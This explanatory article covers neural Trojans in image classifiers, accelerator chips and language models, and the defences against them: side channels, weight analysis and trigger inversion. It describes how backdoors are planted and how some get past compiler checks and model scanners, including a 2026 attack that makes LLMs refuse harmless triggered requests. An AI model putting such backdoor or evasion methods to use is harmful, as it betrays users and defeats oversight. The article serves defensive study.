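# Defences against neural Trojans: adversarial training and side-channel detection of hardware Trojans

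## What a neural Trojan is and what a defender can measure

A neural Trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden function that makes an AI system misbehave when a chosen condition occurs and behave normally otherwise. The condition is called the trigger, and the misbehaviour is called the payload. An attacker can put a Trojan in the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces (a model Trojan), or alter the circuit of the chip that runs the model (a hardware Trojan).

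Chip engineers were publishing on malicious circuitry by 2008. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) later showed in *BadNets* that someone who trains a neural network for others can hide a Trojan in its weights. In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao (2018) moved the attack into the circuit. They also suggested that training the model to withstand small disturbances might force an attacker to alter much more of the circuit to change its output, perhaps enough for the alteration to show in the chip's power draw. They offered this as an opinion and had not yet tested it.

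### From picture to label

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next layer. In Clements and Lao's notation, layer $l$ computes

$$H_l = f_l(W_l \cdot H_{l-1})$$

Here $H_{l-1}$ is the incoming list, $W_l$ is a table of weights, and $f_l$ is a simple fixed function called the activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Each entry of $H_l$ comes from one neuron, which multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies $f_l$ to the sum. With ReLU, a neuron that receives 2 and 3 and has weights 1 and −0.5 computes 2 − 1.5 and outputs 0.5. Changing the second weight to −1 makes the sum −1, so the neuron outputs 0 for that input.

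In an image classifier, $H_0$ is the picture as a list of pixel values. The lists between input and output are the hidden activations. The last layer produces one score, called a logit, for each possible label, and the classifier chooses the label with the highest logit. If a picture yields 4.1 for "stop sign", 1.3 for "speed limit" and 0.2 for "warning", the classifier chooses "stop sign".

During training, a program runs labelled examples through the network, measures the error with a loss function, and adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the network computes new hidden activations and logits for each picture. An accelerator (a chip or circuit built to run neural networks fast) does the arithmetic.

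### The same failure, built twice

A car's image classifier with a neural Trojan might recognise stop signs correctly unless a certain sticker is on the sign, in which case it outputs "speed limit". The sticker is the trigger and the wrong label is the payload.

Gu and colleagues built this failure into the weights by adding mislabelled pictures of stickered signs to the training data. They used 8,612 images of American traffic signs and tried three stickers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In related networks, trained to give any stickered sign a random wrong label, they found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the sticker was present,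 so the trained weights $W$ in effect contained a sticker detector.

Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, caused nearly the same failure without changing the model file. They altered a commercial accelerator design that runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuitry engineers can reconfigure. The altered circuit replaces 30 of the model's weights as they arrive in the chip. The model then classifies a stop sign as a right-of-way sign when a patch covers 6.25% of the image. Inspecting the file or checking its cryptographic fingerprint does not reveal the attack, because the wrong weights exist only inside the accelerator. The circuit grew by 0.24% and ran no slower.

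This chip still computes with bad weights, but other hardware Trojans leave the weights inside the chip unchanged. Clements and Lao altered the operation of selected neurons so that a chosen input produces $H_l + p$ instead of $H_l$, where $p$ is a disturbance just large enough to change the final label. They simulated this in software and did not build a chip. In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) altered the logits at the end of the network. In one version, the circuit swaps the scores of two labels before output. For the road sign above, it would correctly compute 4.1 for "stop sign" and 1.3 for "speed limit", then exchange them.

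*FINN-Tro* also shows that a trigger need not be in the input image. Its circuit counts classifications and acts on every $N$-th one, or on all of them from the $N$-th onward, so a defender cannot find the trigger by searching images for suspicious patterns.

### Why an ordinary test misses it

A careful buyer tests a classifier on labelled pictures that were not used to train it. None of these pictures has the attacker's sticker on it, so the payload never runs, whether the Trojan is in poisoned weights or an altered circuit. Researchers therefore measure a Trojan with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's intended output.

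Suppose a test set holds 200 ordinary signs, of which the classifier gets 184 right, and 50 stop signs with the sticker, of which it labels 47 "speed limit", two "stop sign" and one "warning". Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{184}{200} = 92\%, \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \frac{47}{50} = 94\%$$

The "warning" answer is also wrong, but it does not count as a success because this attacker wanted "speed limit". In an untargeted attack, where any wrong label counts, the success rate would be 48 out of 50, or 96%.

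Any buyer can measure a model's clean accuracy, but measuring the attack success rate requires knowing the trigger. In practice, only the attacker or a researcher who planted the Trojan as an experiment knows it. Published figures show that clean accuracy is a poor indicator of whether a model contains a Trojan.

| Trojan | Clean accuracy without it | Clean accuracy with it | Attack success rate |
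|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, yellow square (Gu and colleagues) | 90.0% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Weights, bomb picture (Gu and colleagues) | 90.0% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Weights, flower picture (Gu and colleagues) | 90.0% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Accelerator circuit (Warnecke and colleagues) | 94.49% | about 94% | 78.15% |

The flower version scored slightly better than the Trojan-free network. In the accelerator case, compressing the Trojan-free model to fit the chip had already lowered its accuracy by about three points, from 97.43% to 94.49%, so a further loss of half a point would not cause concern. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) reports 85% clean accuracy and a 99.2% attack success rate for an untargeted road-sign Trojan.

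Average accuracy can hide some of the damage. With the bomb sticker as trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A buyer who checked each label separately might have noticed the low accuracy, but would have had no Trojan-free version of the model for comparison, and networks are often less accurate on some labels for reasons unrelated to a Trojan.

Attack success rates also need a baseline from a network with no Trojan, tested on the same stickered signs. A sticker covers part of the sign, so it can cause some of the errors that would otherwise be attributed to the Trojan. When Gu and colleagues put stickers on the test signs, their Trojan-free network's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%.

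Clements and Lao measured stealthiness, the share of ordinary inputs on which the altered network and the original give the same answer. This is stricter than comparing clean accuracy, because two networks can both score 92% and still err on different pictures. Clements and Lao's Trojans scored 100% on stealthiness in every setting tested.

Tests of a chip design can fail for a similar reason. FINN, the compiler that Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut attacked, turns a trained network into a circuit and can simulate the result against a reference. The simulation checks a single input and resets the circuit's state each time, so the Trojan's counter never reaches the number that triggers it. A test of a thousand images on the finished board would have exposed the most severe version, which activated at the fifth classification and stayed active, reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small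 images, from 84.19% to 10.00%. Ahmed and colleagues point out that an attacker could set the counter higher, and a test would then have to run for longer than the attacker had planned for.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An attacker can also fool a network that nobody has tampered with. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to see, so that the network gets it wrong. The attacker calculates how each pixel affects the loss and changes the pixel values in the direction that raises it.

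Adversarial training turns this attack into a training method: for each training picture, find an alteration that makes the network fail as badly as possible, then adjust the weights so that it gets the altered picture right. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the procedure into one formula, which amounts to this:

$$\min_{W} \;\; \underset{(x,\,y)}{\text{average}} \;\; \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; L(W,\; x+\delta,\; y)$$

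$L$ is the loss on a picture $x$ whose true label is $y$, and $W$ now stands for the weights of all the layers together. The inner "max" is the attacker's problem of finding the pixel changes $\delta$ that make the loss largest. This worst-case loss is averaged over all the labelled pictures that the network might meet, and the program estimates that average from the training examples. The outer "min" is the trainer's problem of finding the weights that make the average as small as possible. In practice, a program alternates between the two problems and solves the inner one only approximately.

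The set $\mathcal{S}$ is the perturbation budget, which limits $\delta$. Mądry and colleagues used a budget that lets every pixel change by up to a small fixed amount. A low loss under the formula rules out successful attacks inside $\mathcal{S}$, but not outside it. A yellow sticker falls outside this budget because it changes a few pixels by a large amount. The formula also allows $\delta$ to be added to a hidden activation $H_l$ instead of the pixels. This is latent adversarial training, which is closer to what a Trojan in the middle of a circuit does.

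### Planted, found or accidental

An adversarial example and a Trojan can look the same from outside, since in both cases a small change to the picture produces a wrong label. The difference is that someone plants a Trojan in the network in advance, while an adversarial example is found afterwards in a network that was trained honestly. The Trojan's author therefore has more freedom to choose what triggers the wrong label. A sticker that fools an honestly trained network needs a specially computed pattern, but Gu and colleagues could choose a plain yellow square and train the network to respond to it. They expected Trojans to outlast any cure for adversarial examples, reasoning that neural networks are meant to pick out features of the input and treat them specially.

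A defender usually sees only a model's behaviour, which makes a Trojan hard to distinguish from other weaknesses. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a research programme run by the American intelligence agency IARPA, describe false alarms as a major problem throughout. The programme gave research teams thousands of models, about half of them with Trojans, and asked which were which. A detector that found a patch that reliably changed the label might have found a Trojan, an adversarial example, or a badly trained network prone to that mistake. The organisers tried to keep these apart by making their models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could, but the confusion persisted.

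Some accidental faults behave like Trojans. Reese and colleagues use the term "natural Trojans" for shortcuts that a model learns from its data with no attacker involved, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. If most of the yellow marks in a set of training photographs happened to be on speed-limit signs, a road-sign classifier could learn to misread a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign. Anyone who later discovers this can exploit it like a planted Trojan, so fixing the fault may matter more to the car's owner than knowing whether someone put it there deliberately.

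The distinction is somewhat clearer for chips. Manufacturing defects occur at random locations, while an attacker chooses a location where the change will have its intended effect and be hard to detect. Clements and Lao also distinguish hardware Trojans, which are inserted during design or manufacture, from fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip already in use, for example with a laser, to corrupt the weights in its memory.

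### Why a chip's power draw carries information

A side channel is a physical signal that a chip gives off as it works, even when all its outputs are correct. *Intelligent Electromagnetic Sensors for Non-Invasive Trojan Detection* lists signal delay, heat, and electrical quantities such as current, voltage and electromagnetic emission. Side channels became famous through code-breaking in 1998, when Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun showed that a device's power draw can reveal the secret key it is using. Defenders looking for Trojans measure the same signals to learn about the circuit.

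Power draw depends on activity because of how transistors work. A chip represents ones and zeros as high and low voltages on tiny wires. To change a zero to a one, transistors connect the wire to the power supply and charge flows in. To change it back, they let the charge drain away. Every such switch costs a little energy, which ends up as heat. The power that a circuit spends on switching is roughly

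$$P \approx \alpha \, C \, V^2 f$$

where $C$ is the electrical capacitance of the wires and gates, $V$ the supply voltage, $f$ the clock frequency and $\alpha$ the fraction of the circuit that switches in a typical clock cycle. Transistors also leak a small current while they sit idle. A recording of the total over time is a power trace, and its shape depends on which parts of the chip were busy and on what numbers they were handling.

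A Trojan adds to this total. Its payload may sit idle for years, but the part that checks for the trigger has to keep running, and even idle transistors leak current. The additions can be tiny. The road-sign accelerator of Warnecke and colleagues grew by a quarter of a percent. The chips in *FINN-Tro* stayed within 9 milliwatts of Trojan-free versions that drew 1.642 and 2.085 watts, a difference of about half a percent at most. No two Trojan-free chips draw exactly the same power either, because manufacturing never makes two sets of transistors alike. This process variation can hide a small Trojan. Clements and Lao expected side-channel tests to miss theirs for this reason, since their method could change the label of a chosen handwritten digit by altering, on average, 0.03% of the neurons in one layer, or about two out of 5,880.

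## Where Trojans enter and what evidence they leave

No single check finds every neural Trojan, so a defender first has to decide which ones to look for. That depends on who handled the system before it reached its owner. The developers of the road-sign classifier, for example, collect many of their photographs from other people's websites. They may rent a training service or start from a model that someone else has published. A compiler then translates the trained network into a form that a particular chip can run. The chip's designers buy some of their circuit blocks from other companies, and a factory, called a foundry, makes the chip. Even when the car is on the road, an attacker might reach the memory that holds the weights.

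| Entry point | What the attacker must control | What changes physically | A check that could in principle see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Some of the examples that developers collect | Stored examples, and through them the weights | Tracing where each file came from; inspecting the trained weights |
| Training service | The computers or staff that run the training | The weights | Inspecting the weights |
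| Downloaded model | A publisher's account, or a name that resembles it | The weights in the file | Comparing the file with the publisher's original; inspecting the weights |
| Compiler | Part of the software that maps the model to the chip | The generated circuit or instructions | Long test runs on the finished device, compared with the model in software |
| Third-party circuit design | A supplier of ready-made circuit blocks | The circuit of every chip that contains the block | Reading the design; comparing the chip's answers with the model in software |
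| Foundry | The layout files or the production line | Transistors and wires in the finished chips | Comparing chips with the original design, by imaging or side channels |
| Memory in use | Access to a running device, in person or remotely | Stored bits; the circuit stays as designed | Rechecking the stored weights while the device runs |

### Data, training services and downloads

Developers often draw large training sets from many web domains, some of which eventually expire. Anyone who buys an expired domain can replace its files, and developers who still trust the address will download the replacements. Reese and colleagues describe this route, which Will Pearce presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2023. Developers can detect a later swap if the people who assembled the collection recorded a cryptographic fingerprint for each picture, which is a short number computed from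 the file that changes if anything in the file changes. This check doesn't detect pictures that were already malicious when they were collected.

A training service has far more power over the model, since it runs the whole process and returns only the finished weights. Even if the company is honest, an employee could tamper with the model or an outsider could break in. Reese and colleagues report that researchers at the security firm Wiz found vulnerabilities in the AI platforms of SAP and Hugging Face that let them reach other customers' private models.

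The publisher of a downloaded model can plant a Trojan in it, and so can someone posing as the publisher. In a demonstration known as PoisonGPT, researchers offered a tampered model under a name that a careless user could mistake for the real publisher's. Comparing the file's fingerprint with the publisher's exposes an impostor's file, but it can't reveal a Trojan the publisher planted, because a match shows only that the publisher released that file.

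Poisoned data, a dishonest training service and a tampered download all leave the Trojan in the weights. This is the most favourable case for the defender, because the model file contains the whole Trojan, and anyone who has the file can examine it for as long as they like before anyone relies on the model.

### A compiler that passes its own checks

The compiler sits between a model that the defender can inspect and a chip that is much harder to inspect. FINN, the compiler that Ahmed and colleagues attacked, rewrites a trained network as a graph of operations, generates C++ code that describes the circuit, and turns that code into a configuration for an FPGA. They assume the attacker is a rogue developer, or an outsider who controls part of FINN's software. The attacker needs neither the training data nor the trained model. The Trojan enters when FINN generates the C++ code, and it leaves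 the graph and the weights unchanged.

FINN checks the simulated design against a reference, but resets the design before every check, so a Trojan that counts classifications never gets past the first. This Trojan acts on the fifth classification, so a developer could check a thousand pictures this way without triggering it, and every result would match the reference. The comparison is sound, but it is a mistake to assume that a circuit's output depends only on the current picture.

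Ahmed and colleagues built six versions of the Trojan for each of two networks and ran them on a real FPGA board. Once active, the most severe version gives every picture the same label. Accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, fell from 92.96% to 10.12%, about what is expected from giving the same answer every time when there are ten possible labels. The drop on CIFAR-10 was similar. An owner would notice this quickly. The mildest version lowers the score of one label on every fifth picture, and it reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by only 0.90 percentage points.

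An FPGA consists largely of look-up tables, which are small configurable blocks of logic, and flip-flops, which store one bit each. On the MNIST design, the Trojans enlarged the circuit by adding up to 6.71% more look-up tables and 7.49% more flip-flops. A suspicious buyer could detect this by compiling the same network with a clean copy of FINN and comparing the sizes of the two circuits.

Power consumption is a much less reliable sign of a Trojan. Ahmed and colleagues report a change of at most 9 milliwatts, although their table lists one CIFAR-10 version at 11 milliwatts below the baseline. More importantly, ten of the twelve Trojan versions drew less power than the clean design. Since extra circuitry does not save energy, the likely explanation is that the design software rearranges the whole circuit for each version, which changes the total power by more than the Trojan adds. A test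 that flagged only designs drawing more power than the baseline would have caught one of the twelve versions.

### Bought-in designs and the foundry

Warnecke and colleagues altered a Xilinx accelerator, a ready-made block that the company distributes in encrypted form, so a buyer can build it into a product but cannot simply read it. An attacker at this point in the supply chain usually cannot choose which weights to replace, because the model that will run on the block has not been trained yet.

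Warnecke and colleagues solved this by leaving the Trojan empty at manufacture. The attacker later obtains the model from a device in use and loads the replacement weights, for instance through remote access or while the car is in a workshop. The attacker must therefore intervene both during manufacture and after deployment, which Warnecke and colleagues think is within reach of states and multinational corporations. Leaving the Trojan empty also makes acceptance testing harder, because a new chip has no replacement weights yet and so gives no wrong answers to any input. Once loaded, the Trojan activates only for the intended model.

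The attacker also has to balance the attack's success rate against the Trojan's size. On the board, the success rate levelled off at about 83% once the Trojan replaced 40 weights. Warnecke and colleagues chose to replace 30, which lowered the success rate by about five percentage points and made the circuit only 0.24% larger. They report that even replacing 100 weights kept the increase below about one per cent.

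Hardware engineers often look for Trojans by comparing a suspect chip with a golden chip, one they know to be Trojan-free. If the Trojan is in a design bought from a supplier, no golden chip exists, because every chip made from that design contains the Trojan and matches the design files. A chip altered at the foundry, however, differs from the original design, which is still clean. Clements and Lao were worried about this second case, in which a company designs its chips but outsources their manufacture.

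A laboratory can find such a mismatch directly by stripping a sample chip layer by layer, photographing each layer with an electron microscope and reconstructing the circuit from the pictures. This requires rare equipment and skills, and it destroys the sample. Warnecke and colleagues point out that even a state with the means could not do it for large numbers of chips. Finding no mismatch in the sample does not rule out Trojans in other chips, because an attacker at the foundry may have altered only some of them.

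### Tampering with memory

An attacker with access to a running device can change the weights in memory without altering the original model file or the circuit. One method, Rowhammer, repeatedly accesses memory cells until a bit stored in a neighbouring cell flips. Researchers have also flipped bits with lasers in the laboratory. Some of these attacks only ruin the network's accuracy, but others install a Trojan by flipping bits selected to make the network respond to a trigger.

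Warnecke and colleagues consider Rowhammer unreliable in practice. They cite one finding that a single bit flip can take days, and another that a modern compressed network withstands one flip, so the attacker needs several. Rowhammer also leaves evidence that is comparatively easy to detect if someone checks at the right time. The weights in memory will no longer match a fingerprint taken at installation, though a search for extra circuitry will find nothing.

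Some defences try to make the flips useless instead of detecting them. One of these, Forget and Rewire, protects transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. It disguises the most important weights by rerouting connections as the network runs, so that an attacker cannot easily tell which bits matter. The rerouting slows the network and takes up memory. *FaRAccel* (Nazari, Saber Latibari and colleagues, 2025) presents an FPGA circuit meant to reduce the slowdown and memory use.

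### Spiking networks and language models

Most published hardware Trojans attack ordinary image classifiers. Researchers have also designed them for two quite different types of network, and recent examples have even smaller footprints.

Neurons in a spiking network communicate through brief pulses, and each neuron fires only when its accumulated input crosses a threshold. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Raptis, Kling and colleagues, 2025) describes a Trojan that makes one chosen neuron fire continuously. The attacker supplies the training service, the compiler and the chip as one package, which covers three rows of the table above. The trigger is a short, computed input, which lasted 15 milliseconds for a network that recognises hand gestures. The internal pattern it produced occurred in none of the dataset's 1,341 recordings, so ordinary use should not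 set off the Trojan.

After the trigger appears once, the neuron keeps firing regardless of the network's input. On an FPGA that classifies playing cards by suit, accuracy fell from 85% to 25% because the network classified every card as a heart. The Trojan added 62 look-up tables to 44,704 and raised the power from 3.516 to 3.517 watts. Raptis and colleagues nevertheless think physical detection may be possible. The circuit that detects the trigger is always active, while the neurons around it fire only occasionally, so its activity might stand out in electromagnetic or thermal measurements of that part of the chip.

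The other development is a Trojan divided between model and chip. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) changes an image classifier's weights so that one to three neurons respond unusually strongly to the trigger. The chip monitors those neurons and changes the output scores when they respond. Neither half does harm alone. The altered models assigned the attacker's label to at most 0.6% of triggered pictures on an unmodified chip, and to between 93% and 100% on the altered chip.

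In November 2026, the same group extended the idea to language models. In *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*, Amgain, Paria and colleagues (2026) made models with 3 and 7 billion parameters refuse more than 99% of harmless requests that contained the trigger. Another version also succeeded more than 99% of the time. Its trigger is a word that the model itself produces while answering, so a filter that screens incoming text cannot catch it.

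Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2026 article by Dharavath and colleagues on transformer accelerators as another case of severe damage from very little extra circuitry. *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* describes six Trojans that lower a small image network's accuracy gradually, so the owner sees no sudden, obvious failure.

| Trojan | Effect when active | Extra look-up tables | Change in power |
|---|---|---|---|
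| Compiler, MNIST, most severe version (Ahmed and colleagues) | Accuracy 92.96% → 10.12% | 896 (6.5%) | −8 mW on 1.642 W |
| Compiler, CIFAR-10, most severe version (Ahmed and colleagues) | Accuracy 84.19% → 10.00% | 635 (2.5%) | −9 mW on 2.085 W |
| Spiking network (Raptis and colleagues) | Accuracy 85% → 25% | 62 (0.14%) | +1 mW on 3.516 W |
| Gradual damage (*Tiny Changes, Big Drops*) | Accuracy down to 15.2% | up to 136 (0.30%) | under +25 mW |
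| Language model (Amgain and colleagues, 2026) | Over 99% of triggered requests refused | 4 (0.002%) | +7 mW on 10.294 W |

These figures need careful reading because they are differences between two whole designs, which the design software optimises separately. The spiking chip with the Trojan has eight fewer flip-flops than the clean version, even though the Trojan contains memory of its own. The four look-up tables in the last row are also a net difference, and Amgain and colleagues say that such numbers vary slightly from run to run. Their power figures are estimates from the design software. The circuit they modified runs a toy language model of 260,000 parameters, far smaller than the models on which they measured the attack's success.

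A Trojan with a small footprint may still be detectable. The abstract of *HAMLOCK* describes the hardware part as undetectable and gives overheads "as low as 0.01%", but on one compact accelerator the three-neuron version raised power by 3.4%. *HAMLOCK* does not test either of its attacks against side-channel detection. It argues instead that ordinary differences between chips would hide so small a change. That may well be true of a chip's total power draw, but a more local measurement might still detect the change.

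### Cases outside the laboratory

Researchers built all the hardware Trojans described so far to show that they would work. There is little evidence of real attacks, and most of it concerns something other than a neural Trojan.

Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers in model weights "are not currently being seen in the wild". Their programme had tested its detectors on models from public repositories and had not identified any coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Investigators have confirmed that some models in a public repository carried code that attacked the computer of anyone who loaded them, but this was ordinary malware and involved no trigger. The Wiz findings are also confirmed, but they are vulnerabilities that researchers discovered and reported, and they do not show that anyone altered a customer's model.

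Other incidents remain allegations. According to a Chinese news report relayed by Reuters, an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, sabotaged a model's training by altering code. Reese and colleagues caution that information on the case is limited. Even if accurate, the account describes sabotage by an insider and gives no sign of a hidden function activated by a trigger.

*HAMLOCK* cites documented backdoors in military-grade FPGAs and in secure-boot modules, which check a device's software as it starts. These are precedents for hidden functions in chips, but neither is a neural Trojan. For AI accelerators, the paper acknowledges a "lack of widespread observation of incidents". The confirmed cases therefore support the view that an attack on an accelerator is possible, but they give no basis for estimating how often one has happened.

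The absence of sightings is only mildly reassuring, because a Trojan that acts rarely would look like a random hardware fault, as *HAMLOCK* points out, and an owner who replaces a faulty chip has no particular reason to suspect sabotage. A defender with a limited budget still has to rank the risks. Publishing a tampered model takes few resources, whereas altering a chip requires a place inside the supply chain and, in the attack by Warnecke and colleagues, later access to the device. For most users of published models, the download deserves attention first. The maker of a military system, whose enemies include states, also has good reason to spend money on defending the chip.

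### Matching the defence to the entry point

Inspecting a model's weights cannot find a Trojan that leaves them unchanged. In the attack by Warnecke and colleagues, a perfect scanner would correctly classify the road-sign model as clean, but the car would still misread the stop sign. Weight inspection would also miss the Trojans that enter through FINN and the one in the spiking chip.

Divided Trojans change the weights, but in *HAMLOCK* two established model scanners flagged none of the altered classifiers. One scanner searches for a pattern that forces a wrong label, and no such pattern exists on an unmodified chip. The language-model version also behaves normally on unmodified hardware. The smaller model refused 3.31% of triggered requests there, compared with 3.85% for the unaltered model, but refused 99.92% on the altered chip.

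Conversely, a search for extra circuitry will not detect poisoned weights, because a chip that runs them and computes every product correctly is working as designed.

A company that downloads a model and runs it on hardware it trusts should therefore focus on checking the weights. A company that trains its own model but buys an accelerator from an unfamiliar supplier should focus on the chip. Where one supplier both adapts the model and delivers the hardware, as in both attacks by Amgain and colleagues, the customer has to test the two together. Warnecke and colleagues suggest comparing many of the chip's outputs with those of the same model run in software. This can expose a discrepancy arising anywhere in the hardware, but only if the Trojan activates during the test. For a divided Trojan, the software copy must also run on a computer the customer trusts.

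In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, a *HAMLOCK* co-author also recommends examining the manufactured silicon for even tiny additions and monitoring the model's internal behaviour in use. Monitoring can detect the Trojan only once it acts, but physical examination does not have to wait, because the circuitry that detects the trigger is present, and usually drawing power, from the first day. This is the main attraction of side channels for a defender who distrusts the chip and does not know the trigger, even when the signal is a few milliwatts in ten watts.

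## Inspecting and repairing a trained model

The buyer of a downloaded road-sign classifier has its weights, its architecture and perhaps a few hundred ordinary photographs, but does not know whether it contains a Trojan, or what the trigger and target label would be. There are two main ways to look for a Trojan. Weight analysis compares statistics of the model's parameters with those of other models, without running the model. Trigger inversion runs the model repeatedly to search, for each label, for an input pattern that makes the model output that label.

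Much of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from IARPA's TrojAI programme, which Reese and colleagues reported on in January 2026.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

The programme's evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with Trojans. The smallest had a few small layers, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters. In most rounds the evaluators divided the models into three sets. They published a training set so that research teams could build detectors. They kept a test set secret and let teams submit a detector about every twelve hours. They also used a secret holdout set to check whether a team had overfitted its detector to the test set through repeated submissions.

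Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained software package, and the American standards agency NIST ran it on the hidden models using a machine with no network connection, so researchers could not examine suspicious models by hand. Over the years the evaluators also shrank the training sets, in some rounds to one clean model and one with a Trojan, because a real buyer rarely has hundreds of labelled models.

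A detector gives each model a suspicion score. The programme eventually settled on AUC to measure detectors, which is the probability that a randomly chosen Trojan model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. With ten of each there are 100 pairs, and a detector that ranks 93 of them correctly has an AUC of 0.93. Random guessing gives 0.5. Even when the AUC is high, the buyer still has to choose the score above which to reject a model, and lowering it can catch more Trojans but also reject more clean models.

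### Weight analysis

The defender starts with a collection of reference models, some clean and some with Trojans, and computes statistics of the weights in every layer: the smallest, largest and average value, the spread, and often the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns in its input. An ordinary classifier then learns which combinations of statistics are associated with a Trojan. The defender computes the same statistics for the suspect model and uses the classifier to score it.

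The last layer shows why a Trojan might leave a trace. It computes the logit for label $t$ as

$$z_t = w_t \cdot h + b_t$$

where $h$ is the list of activations from the layer before, $w_t$ the weights for that label and $b_t$ a constant called the bias. Suppose training shows the network a stop sign with a yellow sticker and the label "speed limit". The "speed limit" weights then change by an amount proportional to

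$$(1 - p_t)\,h$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the network currently gives to "speed limit". With ReLU, no entry of $h$ is negative, so a step like this can only raise the weights. Real speed-limit signs have the same effect, but the "speed limit" label must also win for stop signs, warning signs and every other sign with a sticker on it. Its weights therefore tend to add up to more than those of the other labels. One TrojAI team built a detector on this, which adds up each label's weights and applies a standard test for a single outlier.

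The sum alone is not reliable. In one Trojan model examined by Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, training had raised the bias and left the weights looking ordinary. In others, only the tails of the weight distribution had shifted. Their scanner combines several such indicators and compares the result with a profile of clean models. On a benchmark with more than 5,000 Trojan image classifiers, it caught 97.17% of the Trojan models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of the clean ones, taking about a millisecond per model.

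At that speed, a model-sharing site could check every upload, but even a false-alarm rate below one per cent would produce many false alarms. If 10 of 10,000 uploaded classifiers had Trojans, the scanner would probably catch nearly all ten, but it would also flag about 95 clean models. Only one in eleven flagged models would have a Trojan, and the site would need a slower test to identify it.

Weight analysis works best when the defender knows which model the suspect model started from. Many published models are fine-tuned, meaning that someone trained an existing model a little further. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so subtracting the original weights leaves mostly the recent changes, where a Trojan is easier to detect. One TrojAI method subtracts a reference model's weights, selects the 1,000 weights that best separate clean from Trojan examples, and combines them in a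 weighted sum. It reached an AUC of 0.99 on image classifiers from 2022.

Models trained from scratch are harder to compare because their neurons come in no fixed order. Swapping two neurons together with their connections moves many weights but changes none of the outputs. Sorting each layer's weights by size avoids this problem. For road-sign classifiers trained from scratch, sorting raised the AUC from 0.44, no better than guessing, to 0.90. Sorting gave worse results for fine-tuned models, where a weight's position carries information. With one type of network, the AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

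Trojans are harder to detect in large models. Overriding the normal answer in a small network takes large changes to a few weights, but in a large network many tiny changes can add up to the same effect, and each is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Detection is hardest when an oversized network has a simple task, because many of its weights barely matter to the task and can encode a Trojan instead. Reese and colleagues found that detection got worse as networks grew, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. They caution that part of the decline may be due to the detector, because a larger network yields more statistics and the detector needs more reference models to learn which of them matter.

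### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion, when it works, gives the buyer a pattern they can paste onto a picture to see the label change, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability that the model contains a Trojan.

The classic method is Neural Cleanse. It takes one label $t$ at a time and asks how little of a picture would have to change for the network to answer $t$ regardless of what the picture shows. To stamp a pattern on a picture $x$, it computes

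$$\hat{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot p$$

where $p$ holds the pattern's colours and $m$ is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. At 0 the original pixel stays, and at 1 the pattern replaces it. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The program then searches for the mask and pattern that solve

$$\min_{m,\,p} \;\; \underset{x}{\text{average}} \; L(W,\hat{x},t) \; + \; \lambda \sum_i |m_i|$$

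The first term is small when the model gives every stamped picture the label $t$. The second adds up the mask, so it is small when the pattern covers little of the picture. The coefficient $\lambda$ balances the two. The weights $W$ stay fixed. The search resembles the attacker's half of adversarial training, except that a single pattern has to work on every picture.

The program repeats the search for every label and compares the sizes. For an invented classifier with seven labels and pictures of 1,024 pixels, the result might be this:

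| Target label | Pixels covered by the smallest pattern |
|---|---|
| Speed limit | 14 |
| Warning | 185 |
| No entry | 195 |
| Stop | 205 |
| Give way | 210 |
| Right of way | 225 |
| Roundabout | 240 |

The program has to paint over almost a quarter of the picture to make any sign look like a roundabout sign, but only 14 pixels to make it look like a speed limit sign. The median size of the painted area is 205 pixels, and the median distance from that median is 20. Multiplying this distance by 1.48 to make it comparable to a standard deviation gives about 30. "Speed limit" is 191 pixels below the median, or 6.4 of these units, while "roundabout" is only 1.2 units above it. With a typical cut-off of 2, the program flags "speed limit" as the probable target of a Trojan.

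Neural Cleanse needs more than eight days to check a model with 250 labels, according to Yu and colleagues. K-Arm, a method from the TrojAI programme, cuts the time by 62% to 99% by working on one label at a time and prioritising those whose patterns are small or shrinking fast. It also picks labels partly at random, so that it returns to some that looked unpromising. In one model, the pattern for the true target label was larger than many others until the fifth round, so a search that stopped early would have missed it.

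Object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture, take much more work to scan because each box in the picture is a possible target. Existing scanners took 50 hours per model on average, while one TrojAI round allowed ten minutes. A scanner called ODSCAN cut the scanning time to a few hundred seconds by first selecting the most suspicious pairs of labels and then dropping unpromising boxes during the search.

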